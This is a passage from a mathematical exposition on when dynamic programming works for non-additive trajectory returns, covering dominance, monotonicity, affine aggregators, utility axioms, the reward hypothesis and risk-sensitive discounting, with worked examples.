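The mean is not recursive on its own scale, so it must fail this check. The failure also changes which plan is best. Suppose an agent reaches a state from which it can finish with either one step worth 3 or two steps worth 2.5 each. On its own, the shorter remainder is better, with a mean of 3 rather than 2.5. But if the agent took one step worth 0 to reach this state, the means of the whole trajectories are 3/2 = 1.5 and 5/3 ≈ 1.67, so the longer one is better.

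A solver that keeps only the best remainder returns the wrong plan here, even if it stores the count and the sum. At the later state it compares 3 with 2.5, keeps the pair (1, 3) and discards (2, 5). When it puts the 0 in front, it gets (2, 3) and reports 1.5, but the discarded pair would have given (3, 5), or 5/3.

Always choosing the longer remainder can also give a lower mean. With a leading step of $r$, finishing at once gives a mean of $(r+3)/2$ and the longer remainder gives $(r+5)/3$, so finishing at once is better exactly when $r$ is above 1. If another path to the same state earns 4, for example, the means are 3.5 and 3. The longer remainder gives the first step less weight in the mean, so it helps only when that step is low.

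If every episode has the same length and the state includes a clock, the problem disappears. An aggregator that uses the clock value as an input increases with $v$, so we can optimise the mean by working backwards from the final step, as we would for a sum.

### Keeping every remainder that could still be best

When lengths vary, the remedy is to discard a remainder only if it can never turn out to be the better one. Say that $y$ dominates $x$ if

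$$u(p, y) \ge u(p, x) \quad \text{for every sequence of steps } p,$$

including the empty one. Discarding $x$ is then safe, because we can replace it with $y$ in any plan without loss. Dominance also survives an extra step: if $y$ dominates $x$, then $r$ followed by $y$ dominates $r$ followed by $x$, since any prefix of the longer sequences is also a prefix of the shorter ones once we attach $r$ to it. A solver can therefore discard dominated remainders at every state as it works backwards, whatever the return. With a monotone aggregator, the remainder with the higher return always dominates, which is why one number per state is enough.

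For the mean, a remainder dominates another of the same length if its sum is at least as large. If the lengths differ and step values can be anything, neither dominates, because the shorter remainder is better after a sufficiently good start and the longer one after a sufficiently bad start. The solver must therefore keep the largest sum for each possible length. In the example, it keeps both (length, sum) pairs, (1, 3) and (2, 5), and puts the 0 in front to get (2, 3) and (3, 5) before comparing the means. With at most twenty steps left, it stores up to twenty pairs per state instead of one number, and the work grows accordingly. If no step value is negative, it can discard more pairs, because a shorter remainder dominates any longer one whose sum is no larger.

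The solver has to do more work as the statistic gets larger. To minimise the variance, it has to keep the smallest sum of squares for each combination of count and sum. If the step values are whole numbers from 0 to 5, twenty steps allow 1,070 such combinations. If they are arbitrary real numbers, every plan may have a different sum, and the solver can end up storing all million plans. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming with Returns in Partially Ordered Sets* shows that Bellman's principle still holds for undominated returns, but argues that finding them takes much more effort than finding a single greatest return.

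We can maximise the mean with less computation, using only sums. A plan's mean exceeds a target $c$ exactly when its step values, each reduced by $c$, add up to more than 0. We start with the 1.5 that the faulty solver returned. After subtracting 1.5 from every step, the short plan totals 0 and the long one 0.5, so the long plan has a higher mean. Its mean, 5/3, becomes the new target. The totals are now −1/3 and 0, so no plan has a higher mean and the search ends. Each round is an ordinary backward optimisation of a sum. Each new target is the mean of a better plan, so the search must end if there are finitely many plans.

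### Aggregators that reverse the order everywhere

A return that fails the test can still be easy to optimise if the order reverses predictably. *The Second Principle of Optimality* (Iwamoto, 1977) studies aggregators under which a better remainder never improves the total. One can then maximise the total by minimising the remainder, and minimise that remainder by maximising what follows it, so the recursion alternates between the two.

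In one of Iwamoto's examples the task is to divide a budget $c$ into non-negative amounts $x$, $y$ and $z$ so as to maximise

$$\frac{1+x}{x + \dfrac{1+y}{y+1+z}}.$$

The inner fraction is in the denominator, so it should be small. If $s$ is left after choosing $x$, and $y + z = s$, the inner fraction equals $(1+y)/(1+s)$, which is smallest at $y = 0$. The outer fraction is then largest at $x = 0$, where it equals $1 + c$. A solver that maximised at both stages would choose $y = s$, making both the inner fraction and the total 1 for any $x$. With a budget of $c = 3$, it would get 1 instead of 4.

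Iwamoto's recursion also handles problems in which some stages preserve the order and others reverse it. When the return is a product and the sign of each factor depends on the action, the direction can differ within a single stage, so a solver needs two numbers per state, the largest and the smallest product. For example, a step of −2 turns remainders with products of 5 and 1 into −10 and −2, which makes the first look worse, but an earlier step of −3 turns these into 30 and 6. A solver that keeps both products at each state finds the 30, because the new largest product comes from the old largest when the step is positive and from the old smallest when it is negative.

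### Weak and strict monotonicity

The maximum is monotone, so backward optimisation finds the best return, but Bellman's principle does not hold for it as stated. Suppose the first step is worth 5 and the agent can then earn either 1 or 3. Both trajectories have a maximum of 5, so both are optimal, even though the remainder [1] is worse than [3]. The objective does not penalise poor behaviour after the peak.

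An aggregator is strictly monotone if a better remainder always makes the total better. The table gives the effect of raising the remainder's return $v$ while the first step stays the same.

| Aggregator | Effect of a better remainder | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| r + v | raises the total | strict |
| r + γv with γ > 0 | raises the total | strict |
| r + γv with γ = 0 | none | weak |
| max(r, v) | none while v stays below r | weak |
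| min(r, v) | none once v is above r | weak |
| r × v with every r > 0 | raises the total | strict |
| r × v with some r = 0 and none negative | none after a zero | weak |
| r × v with some r < 0 | lowers the total after a negative step | not monotone |
| a(t) + m(t)v | depends on the sign of the multiplier m(t) | strict if all m(t) > 0, weak if some are 0 and none negative |

Furukawa and Iwamoto separate two principles accordingly. Take an optimal plan with first step $r$ and remainder $x$, and let $y$ be a best remainder from the same state. Since no plan beats the optimum,

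$$f(r, u(x)) \;\le\; f(r, u(y)) \;\le\; f(r, u(x)),$$

where the first inequality is monotonicity. The two totals are therefore equal. This is the weak principle: the remainder of an optimal plan need not be optimal, but replacing it with an optimal one does not change the total. If $f$ is strictly monotone and $x$ is worse than $y$, the first inequality is strict, which is a contradiction. So $x$ must be optimal, as Bellman's principle requires.

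The difference matters to anyone who wants all the optimal plans. For the maximum, backward optimisation keeps [3] at the second state and never produces the equally good trajectory 5, 1. *Representation of discrete optimization problems by discrete dynamic programs* distinguishes a strong representation, in which the recursion yields every optimal solution, from a weak one, in which it yields at least one, and associates Bellman's principle with the strong kind. A suboptimal remainder also proves that the whole plan is suboptimal under a sum, but not under a maximum.

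Even for sums, the principle covers only the states that a policy reaches. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* refutes one reading of the principle with an example of a policy that is optimal from the start but takes a bad action in a state it reaches with probability zero.

With a minimum, ties can hide differences that people care about. Suppose two routes both start with a link of bandwidth 1, and their best onward bandwidths are 10 and 2. Both score 1. *Selecting preferred solutions in the minimax approach to dynamic programming problems* calls this the "drowning effect" and considers finer comparisons such as LexiMin, which compares the lowest values first and moves to the next-lowest whenever there is a tie. LexiMin prefers the route with onward bandwidth 10. For routes of equal length it is strictly monotone, since adding the same link to two different sorted lists doesn't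 change which ranks higher. However, the statistic is now the whole sorted list, as for the median.

A smooth substitute for the maximum still needs only one number as its statistic, but it changes the objective. Tang and colleagues include the aggregator $\log(e^r + e^v)$, which behaves much like a maximum but is strictly monotone. It gives about 5.02 for the trajectory 5, 1 and 5.13 for 5, 3, so the trajectory with the better remainder scores higher. But it gives 5.59 for 4.9, 4.9, ranking that trajectory above the other two even though its maximum is lower.

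### Conditions for dynamic programming beyond sums

In Bellman's first model, the return depends only on the final state, so the aggregator outputs the remainder's return unchanged. That aggregator is monotone, so the question of which returns satisfy the principle of optimality did not arise. Furukawa and Iwamoto later objected that Bellman had not justified the principle in precise mathematical form, which left its scope unexplained.

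*Composition Principles for Synthesis of Optimal Multistage Processes* (Mitten, 1964) gives several simple conditions on the function that combines the returns of subprocesses. These conditions are sufficient for building an optimal process from optimal subprocesses, whether the subprocesses follow one another or run in parallel. *Elements of sequential decision processes* (Denardo, 1966) assumes only that increasing the return from future states cannot decrease present returns, and proves that every such problem has a policy that is optimal for all states simultaneously.

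Endless trajectories need another condition, because they have no last step from which to start the calculation. Denardo's 1967 abstract model relies on contraction. An aggregator is a contraction if changing the remainder's return by some amount changes the total by at most a fixed fraction of that amount, as happens with a discount factor below 1. The equation for the best return, $V(s) = \max_a f(r(s,a), V(s'))$, then has exactly one solution.

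But contraction cannot replace monotonicity. For example, suppose an agent in a single state chooses a reward of 0 or 1 at every step forever, with $f(r, v) = r - v/2$. The equation is $V = 1 - V/2$, and its only solution is 2/3, the return from always choosing 1. Alternating between 1 and 0, starting with 1, gives $u = 1 - (0 - u/2)/2$, so $u = 4/3$, twice as much.

An aggregator that is monotone but not a contraction has a different weakness, because its value equation can have more than one solution. If a state loops forever with a step value of 3 and the aggregator is the maximum, the equation is $V = \max(3, V)$. Every number from 3 upwards solves it, although the actual return is 3. Iterating from an initial guess of 0 gives 3, but a guess of 10 stays at 10.

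*Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2022) organises its theory around these two properties. It replaces the aggregator with a function $H(x, u, J)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $J$ a table of values for all states. Because $H$ can use the whole table, the same framework covers random transitions and opponents who choose the worst outcome. Monotonicity now means that raising entries of $J$ never lowers $H$. When both properties hold, the optimality equation has a unique solution, applying the equation repeatedly converges to that solution from any bounded initial guess, and a fixed policy is optimal exactly when its actions attain the optimum in the equation. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, also works. With monotonicity alone, any of these guarantees can weaken or fail.

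The values need not be single numbers. *Dynamic Programming in Multiplicative Lattices* (Brown and Strauch, 1964) establishes the principle of optimality for a class of problems in which some outcomes cannot be compared. *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (Mitten, 1974) replaces the numerical objective with preference relations and gives conditions under which the backward procedure still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. For preferences, the natural counterpart of monotonicity is that someone who prefers one remainder to another does not change their mind when the same step comes before both.

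Mitten's problems had a finite horizon. Sobel's *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (1975) extended the approach to an infinite horizon and proved that an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy is optimal. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step. Bertsekas places Morin's work in the same line of research. Morin's *Monotonicity and the principle of optimality* (1982) deals with functional equations for finite dynamic programs. Henig (1994) criticised the earlier work on preferences, including Mitten's and Sobel's, for not checking whether the preference orders behind the algorithms imply that any value function exists.

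How restrictive monotonicity is depends on which problems one considers. Bertsekas writes that nearly all mappings related to dynamic programming satisfy it, whereas *Multicriteria Finite Dynamic Programming* finds the conditions that ensure it "fairly restrictive" in practice. Bertsekas looks at problems that people already solve with dynamic programming, most of which add up costs, while the other work starts from general preferences over several criteria. Someone with a new trajectory objective is in the second situation and should test the objective for reversals before trusting a backward solver.

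## Checking that the aggregate still works when outcomes are uncertain

The tests so far assumed that every action has one known outcome. When outcomes are random, the Bellman equation applies the aggregator to the average return of the rest of the trajectory rather than its actual return. Only one family of aggregators gives the right answer in every such case.

### When the expected remainder is enough

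Let $V$ be the random return of the remainder, and fix the first step value $r$. Replacing $V$ by its average is valid if

$$\mathbb{E}[f(r, V)] = f(r, \mathbb{E}[V]).$$

This holds for every distribution of $V$ if and only if $f$ is affine in the remainder, meaning $f(r, v) = b + mv$, where $b$ and $m$ can depend on $r$ but not on $v$.

If $f$ has this form, both sides equal $b + m\,\mathbb{E}[V]$. For the converse, let $V$ be $v_1$ with probability $p$ and $v_0$ otherwise. The equation becomes

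$$f\big(r,\; p v_1 + (1-p) v_0\big) = p\, f(r, v_1) + (1-p)\, f(r, v_0).$$

As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the remainder on the left goes from $v_0$ to $v_1$, while the right-hand side changes at a constant rate from $f(r, v_0)$ to $f(r, v_1)$. Therefore, the graph of $f$ is a straight line between any two returns.

The two coefficients can differ from one transition to the next. With $t = (s, a, s')$ for the transition, the general aggregator is $r(t) + m(t)v$, and its Bellman equation for a fixed policy is

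$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r(t) + m(t)\, v_\pi(s')\,\big].$$

The maximum fails because it stays at $r$ until $v$ reaches $r$, and only then starts to rise. A solver that averages $v$ before taking the maximum therefore undervalues gambles. In the earlier example of a 2 followed by 0 or 4, it gets 2 instead of 3. The minimum rises with $v$ until $v$ reaches $r$ and then stays flat, so averaging first makes the solver overvalue gambles.

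The graph needs to be straight only across the returns that can occur. Suppose the can-collecting robot earns 1 in each successful period, meaning one in which it finds at least five cans, and 0 in any other, and the return is the maximum. All step values and returns are then 0 or 1, so $\max(r, v) = r + (1 - r)v$. This is affine in $v$ with multiplier $1 - r$, so periods after the first success don't affect the return. The expected maximum is the probability of at least one success, and it satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation.

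One can check an unfamiliar return without any probabilities. Take several remainders that can follow the same transition $t$, and compute

$$\frac{u(t, x) - u(t, y)}{u(x) - u(y)}$$

for each pair $x$, $y$ with different returns. An affine aggregator gives the same ratio for every pair, and the ratio is its multiplier. For the discounted sum it is always $\gamma$. For the maximum after a step of 5, remainders worth 0, 6 and 10 become trajectories worth 5, 6 and 10, so the ratio is 1/6 for the lower two and 1 for the upper two. A recursive return only has to keep ties as ties, and a monotone aggregator also has to keep the order. Under uncertainty the relative sizes of the gaps have to stay the same as well.

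### A choice that depends on the past

When the aggregate is a maximum, storing the whole distribution of the remainder's return instead of its average would give correct values for a fixed policy, but it would not determine which action the agent should take.

Suppose the agent wants to maximise the expected value of its best step, and can finish with either a sure 6 or an even chance of 0 or 10. With no earlier rewards, the sure 6 is better, because the gamble averages 5. If the agent has already earned a 5, the sure option still makes its best step 6, but the gamble makes it 5 or 10, an average of 7.5. The preference reverses because the earlier 5 replaces the 0 as the worst result, even though both distributions are fully known and neither has changed.

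If the best earlier value $b$ is between 0 and 6, the gamble gives an expected maximum of $(b + 10)/2$, which exceeds the sure 6 exactly when $b$ is above 2. An agent therefore needs to know whether $b$ is above 2 to choose correctly. Suppose the first step gives a reward of 0 or 5 with equal probability. Always taking the sure 6 gives an expected maximum of 6, and always gambling gives (5 + 7.5)/2 = 6.25. Gambling only after the 5 gives (6 + 7.5)/2 = 6.75. A policy based on the current state alone can match this only if the state includes the best value so far.

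The maximum passed the previous test because it is monotone, but monotonicity preserves only the order of sure remainders, not that of gambles.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

To find out which objectives avoid such reversals, we can start from preferences instead of formulas. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Write $L \succsim M$ if someone likes lottery $L$ at least as much as $M$, and $L \sim M$ if they are indifferent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for such preferences:

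- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$.
- Transitivity: if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$.
- Continuity: if $L \succsim M \succsim N$, some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good as $M$.
- Independence: $L \succsim M$ if and only if $pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N$, for any $N$ and any $p$ above 0.

Independence is the most contested of the four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a banana. They should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. If the coin comes up chocolate, they get the same thing either way, and if it doesn't, they get the apple instead of the banana.

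Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the better of any two lotteries has the higher expected utility. If there is a best and a worst outcome, we can give them utilities 1 and 0. By continuity, every other outcome $x$ is as good as some lottery that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise, and that $p$ is the utility of $x$. Only the values 1 and 0 were arbitrary, so any other utility function for the same preferences has the form $c + du$ with $d > 0$. The results below all depend on this uniqueness.

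*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) takes finite trajectories as the outcomes. The four axioms then justify maximising the expected value of some trajectory score, but they don't restrict the score. It can give each trajectory an unrelated number, so the best action can depend on the whole history. For example, the axioms allow trajectories to be scored by their maximum per-step value, with the expected value of that maximum as the objective.

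### Memorylessness gives an affine return

The axiom that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add is memorylessness. For every trajectory $\tau$ that ends in a state $s$, and all lotteries $L$ and $M$ over what happens from $s$ onwards,

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L \succsim M,$$

where $\tau \cdot L$ means $\tau$ followed by $L$. This is monotonicity for gambles, and the choice between a sure 6 and an even chance of 0 or 10 violates it.

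Together with the four axioms, memorylessness holds if and only if the utility has the form

$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau), \qquad m(t) > 0,$$

with a utility of 0 for the empty trajectory. To see why, fix a transition $t$ and consider two ways of scoring what follows it. One uses $u(\tau)$ and the other $u(t \cdot \tau)$. Both rank lotteries by their expected score, and by memorylessness they rank them identically. Since utilities are unique up to a shift and a positive factor, $u(t \cdot \tau)$ must be a constant plus a positive multiple of $u(\tau)$. The constant is $r(t)$ and the multiple is $m(t)$. Conversely, adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number never changes a ranking.

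Earlier, we asked when a calculation with averages is correct and arrived at affine aggregators. The theorem gives the same family, but it starts from the requirement that the past should not affect choices. Changing the algorithm therefore cannot solve the problem with the expected maximum as long as the state leaves out the best value so far, because the right choice depends on that value.

The agent therefore also needs no memory. After any trajectory $\tau$, the total utility is $u(\tau)$ plus the product of the multipliers along $\tau$ times the utility of what comes next. The agent can no longer change $u(\tau)$ or the product, and the product is positive, so the continuation that is best from the current state is also best overall. For infinite trajectories, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh have to assume that the expected utilities converge.

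### Additivity and path-obliviousness

Ordinary undiscounted rewards require every multiplier to be 1, so they need a stronger axiom, additivity. Memorylessness allows one to swap the past of a whole lottery, while additivity also allows one to swap it in only part of a lottery. Suppose that, with the same probability $p$, one mixture yields $\tau_1$ followed by $L$ and another yields $\tau_1$ followed by $M$. Otherwise, they yield two further lotteries, which may differ. If $\tau_2$ ends in the same state as $\tau_1$, replacing $\tau_1$ with $\tau_2$ in both mixtures must not change the preference between them.

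The proof that this forces $m(t) = 1$ begins with a triviality. An even chance of $\tau$ or nothing is as good as an even chance of nothing or $\tau$. By additivity, we can put $t$ in front of the first item on each side, which gives

$$\tfrac12 (t \cdot \tau) + \tfrac12 (\text{nothing}) \;\sim\; \tfrac12 t + \tfrac12 \tau.$$

In utilities, this is $r(t) + m(t)u(\tau) = r(t) + u(\tau)$, so $m(t) = 1$ whenever $u(\tau)$ is not 0.

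Additivity lets one judge the parts of a trajectory separately, but memorylessness alone does not guarantee this. Suppose the first leg of a journey is either A, with $r = 2$ and $m = 0.1$, or B, with $r = 1$ and $m = 1$, and the second leg is worth 10 or 5. Judged separately, A is better than B and 10 is better than 5. But A followed by 10 is worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while B followed by 5 is worth 1 + 1 × 5 = 6.

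In some tasks only the final position matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, unlike gymnastics and diving, where judges score the movements themselves. Their axiom for such cases, path-obliviousness, allows one to replace part of a lottery with another that has a different start and route, as long as the distribution over final states stays the same. The utility of a trajectory from $s$ to $s'$ is then $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ for some function $\phi$ of states, called a potential.

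Path-obliviousness implies additivity, so a trajectory's utility is the sum of its per-step values. It also implies that any two routes between the same states have the same utility. If every state is reachable from some $s_0$, we can set $\phi(s_0) = 0$ and let $\phi(s)$ be the utility of any route from $s_0$ to $s$. A route from $s_0$ through $s$ to $s'$ has total utility $\phi(s')$, so the part from $s$ to $s'$ has utility $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$, which is 0 when the route returns to the state where it began.

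| Axioms | Form of the utility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The four axioms alone | any number for each trajectory | maximum |
| With memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u, with m(t) > 0 | discounted sum, product of positive step values |
| With additivity | r(t) + u | number of cans collected |
| With path-obliviousness | φ(s′) − φ(s) | result of a chess game |

### Products of positive step values

The product appears in the second row although it looks nothing like a sum. Putting a factor $r$ in front of a remainder with product $P$ gives $rP$, which is affine in $P$ with multiplier $r$. To start from 0 instead of 1, let $u = P - 1$. Then

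$$u(r, x) = r\,P(x) - 1 = (r - 1) + r\,u(x),$$

so the step value in the theorem's sense is $r - 1$ and the multiplier is $r$. If an investment grows by factors of 1.1 and then 1.2, the calculation gives 0.1 + 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.32, a gain of 32%.

The product isn't additive. Let $t$ double the agent's money and let $\tau$ triple it. An even chance of both or neither gives an average factor of (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5, but an even chance of one or the other gives (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. An agent that maximises the expected product will therefore favour gambles in which its good steps occur together.

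Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing how trajectories rank when outcomes are certain. When outcomes are random, it changes the objective, because expected values depend on the distances between scores as well as their order. For example, an even chance of a factor of 2 or 0.5 has an expected product of 1.25, which is higher than a certain factor of 1.2. But the logarithms of 2 and 0.5 cancel, so the gamble's expected logarithm is 0, which is lower than the logarithm of 1.2.

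### Multipliers that a constant discount cannot imitate

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derived an affine recursion three years earlier in a different way. One of his examples is a walker who moves along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. The table gives utilities for seven plans, and its last column shows the result of fitting a constant discount factor of 0.9 to the first five.

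| Plan | Utility | With a constant discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle, one more step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| High, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| High, one more step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

One more step on the high path turns a plan worth 70 into one worth 60, so its step value must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and an endless series of such steps is worth −30. On the middle path, the same calculation gives −2 per step and −20 in total. These totals rank the high path below the middle one, although the high path has higher utility. Changing the discount factor would not help, because for any $\gamma$ below 1 the high path's total is $(60 - 70\gamma)/(1 - \gamma)$, which is always 10 lower than the middle path's total of $(70 - 80\gamma)/(1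 - \gamma)$.

The utilities fit if the multiplier can differ between paths. In the supplement, Pitis gives a step on the high path a value of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5, so staying there forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and taking one more step before jumping is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. A step on the middle path has a value of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875.

Pitis defines preferences over prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a complete policy. He doesn't use trajectories because one that passed a dangerous spot without an accident contains no record of what the agent would have done after an accident. He adds to the four axioms that two prospects are equally good if they generate the same random process. He also requires dynamic consistency, which means that preferences between plans stay the same before and after the agent takes the action leading to them. This condition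 plays the role of memorylessness. He also assumes that preferences depend on the current state and not on the history, and a further axiom ensures that the very distant future contributes almost nothing. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their approach simpler because it adds one axiom and uses a countable set of outcomes. Pitis concedes that people would find it hard to state preferences over prospects.

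A multiplier can also exceed 1. Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) excluded this because repeating the transition forever would make the utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that endless repetition may be impossible, just as no chess game consists of the same pawn move repeated. Suppose a step on the high path has value 25 and multiplier 1.5, and the walker slips to the middle path half the time. If the best plan from the middle path is worth 80, the utility of trying to stay on the high path is $U = 25 + 1.5\,(U/2 + 40)$, so $U = 340$. The utility is finite because the chance of still being on the high path shrinks faster than the product of the multipliers grows.

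A designer who cares only about optimal behaviour can still use a constant discount. Pitis proves that for any constant below 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the utilities of the best policy. The last column of the table is an example, with the correct best values of 100, 80 and 70 for the three levels. It is wrong only about plans that an optimal walker would never follow. But a learning agent spends much of its time following such plans, and may have to settle for one of them.

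### What the reward hypothesis requires

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the claim that we can understand every goal or purpose as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues made this precise enough to prove something about it. They interpret its terms as follows:

- A goal is a preference relation over probability distributions of finite histories, which are sequences of observations and actions.
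- One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, one always weakly prefers the histories it produces.
- A cumulative sum may include a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the transition.
- The hypothesis holds for a goal if some reward and discount function rank all policies as the goal does.

If the reward could depend on the entire history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would be enough, because the reward for a transition would be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But an agent might have to remember the whole history to compute that reward. The hypothesis is more interesting for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current transition.

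For these, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal $\gamma$-Indifference. With $q = 1/(1 + \gamma(t))$, it requires

$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A$$

for every transition $t$ and all lotteries $A$ and $B$ over histories.

In terms of utilities, the axiom is $u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$. Putting a transition $t$ in front of two futures shrinks the difference between their utilities by the same factor for any two futures. This is the ratio test from above, written as a preference between lotteries. For example, suppose $t$ has a step value of 2 and a discount of 0.5, and $A$ and $B$ are worth 10 and 4. With $t$ in front, they are worth 7 and 4. The left-hand lottery is then worth ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 4 = 6, and the right-hand one is worth ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 10 = 6.

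The proof only requires setting $B$ to the empty history, which has utility 0. The equation then becomes $u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(A)$, where $r(t)$ is the utility of $t$ alone. A goal therefore has a Markov reward of this kind if and only if it satisfies all five axioms.

The fifth axiom is close to memorylessness but allows a different range of discounts. It excludes discounts above 1, which rules out the expected product of growth factors. It allows a discount of 0, which is needed to mark the end of an episode. Strictly speaking, memorylessness excludes 0, because a transition with that discount makes all futures equally good, even those that were not equally good before. Bowling and colleagues state that the two axioms are equivalent if the discount can be any non-negative number, but their proof assumes that it is positive. When every discount is 1, the fifth axiom is equivalent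 to additivity.

They also show how to obtain the reward and discount functions by asking for preferences. One compares each transition, both alone and twice in a row, with probability mixtures of the best and worst of these short histories to get a utility for each. Since $u(t \cdot t) = r(t) + \gamma(t)r(t)$, the discount $\gamma(t)$ is $u(t \cdot t)/r(t) - 1$. If $r(t)$ is 0, this division is undefined, and one has to put $t$ in front of some other history instead.

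The theorem settles the hypothesis only under these interpretations. The third is generous, because most people who speak of a cumulative sum mean one with a constant discount or none, and the example of the walker on the cliff shows that this restriction would exclude some goals. The second leaves two policies unranked if they keep overtaking each other as the histories get longer. Since goals are preferences over histories, the theorem does not apply to a goal that distinguishes between policies with identical histories.

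### Linear and exponential utilities of a total

Many objectives combine an ordinary sum with an attitude to risk. For example, an investor may want to maximise the expected square root of the total gain, so that each extra pound adds less value as the gain grows. The affine condition shows which utilities of an undiscounted total an agent can optimise without remembering what it has earned.

Let $g$ be the utility of the total, increasing and smooth. After the agent has earned $x$, it should judge a remainder $y$ by $g(x + y)$. For its choices not to depend on $x$, this must rank gambles as $g(y)$ does, so there are numbers $c(x)$ and $m(x)$ with

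$$g(x + y) = c(x) + m(x)\,g(y).$$

Differentiating with respect to $y$ gives $g'(x + y) = m(x)\,g'(y)$, and setting $y = 0$ gives $m(x) = g'(x)/g'(0)$, so the function $h = g'/g'(0)$ satisfies $h(x + y) = h(x)h(y)$. The only continuous solutions of this equation with $h(0) = 1$ are $h(x) = e^{\lambda x}$. If $\lambda = 0$, $g$ is linear. Otherwise, up to a shift and a positive factor, $g(x) = (e^{\lambda x} - 1)/\lambda$. The agent seeks risk if $\lambda$ is positive and avoids it if $\lambda$ is negative.

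Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. With a square-root utility, the sure 4 has utility 2 and the gamble has expected utility 1.58, so the agent should take the 4. But if it has already earned 5, the sure 4 gives √9 = 3 and the gamble gives (√5 + √15)/2 = 3.05, so it should gamble. With an exponential utility and $\lambda = -0.2$, the gamble is as good as a sure 2.83, called its certainty equivalent, so the agent takes the 4. After earning 5, it compares 9 with 7.83 and still takes the 4.

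The exponential utility is a product in disguise, since $e^{\lambda(r + y)} = e^{\lambda r} e^{\lambda y}$. Each step multiplies what follows by $e^{\lambda r}$. Howard and Matheson used this in 1972 for a Bellman equation, which in terms of certainty equivalents is

$$V(s) = \max_a \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\, e^{\lambda (r + V(s'))}.$$

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a more general result that covers any numerical measure of the distribution of the total, not only expected utilities. Their solver keeps the full distribution at every state. Backward optimisation is correct in every finite-horizon decision process only if the measure satisfies the independence axiom and adding the same constant to two distributions never reverses their order. For each condition, they build a two-step process in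 which the solver fails if the measure violates it. Independence and continuity reduce the measure to an expected utility, and the condition on constants then leaves only linear and exponential utilities. Quantiles such as the median are not continuous in the required sense, so this reduction does not cover them, but the independence condition already rules them out.

This limits distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of returns. It can evaluate many more measures, but backward optimisation is exact only for those that ordinary dynamic programming already handles. Marthe and colleagues still see benefits in learning the distribution, such as more stable training.

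Evaluating a policy is easier than choosing one. The expected square of the total, for example, follows from

$$\mathbb{E}[(r + G)^2] = r^2 + 2r\,\mathbb{E}[G] + \mathbb{E}[G^2],$$

so two numbers per state are enough for a fixed policy. But an agent that maximises this square prefers an even chance of 0 or 4 (worth 8) to a sure 2.5 (worth 6.25), and after earning 2 it prefers the sure option (20.25 against 20).

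### Why discounting spoils the exponential case

With a discount factor, the utility of the total becomes

$$e^{\lambda(r + \gamma G)} = e^{\lambda r}\, e^{(\lambda\gamma) G}.$$

The remainder now has the exponent $\lambda\gamma$ instead of $\lambda$, so the agent should be less sensitive to risk when judging it. After $h$ steps the exponent is $\lambda\gamma^h$. (Marthe and colleagues print $\gamma^{-h}$, but the derivation gives $\gamma^h$ when the return is measured from step $h$.) For example, suppose $\lambda = -0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent can choose between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble is as good as a sure 2.83 at the start, 3.96 after eight steps and 4.05 after nine. The agent should therefore switch to gambling after nine steps, because discounting has made the stakes smaller from the perspective of the first step, and risk matters less when the stakes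 are small.

The best policy therefore depends on time as well as on the state. Chung and Sobel showed in 1987 that dynamic programming still works if the solver changes the utility at every step. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) extends this approach to other discount schedules and risk measures. In its finite-horizon method, policies depend on the time and on a running record of past rewards. Backward induction then finds an optimal policy for every risk measure that satisfies a condition similar to independence.

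Their opening example shows how risk and delay interact. An agent on a grid heads for one of six cells, each farther away than the last, with a discount factor of 0.8. If it maximises the expected reward, it goes to the second cell, which gives a reward of 70 or 0 with equal probability. With an exponential utility and $\lambda = -0.5$, it goes to the third, which gives 40 or 10. With $\lambda = -1.5$, it goes to the fourth, which gives a guaranteed 20.

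### Replacing the expectation at every step

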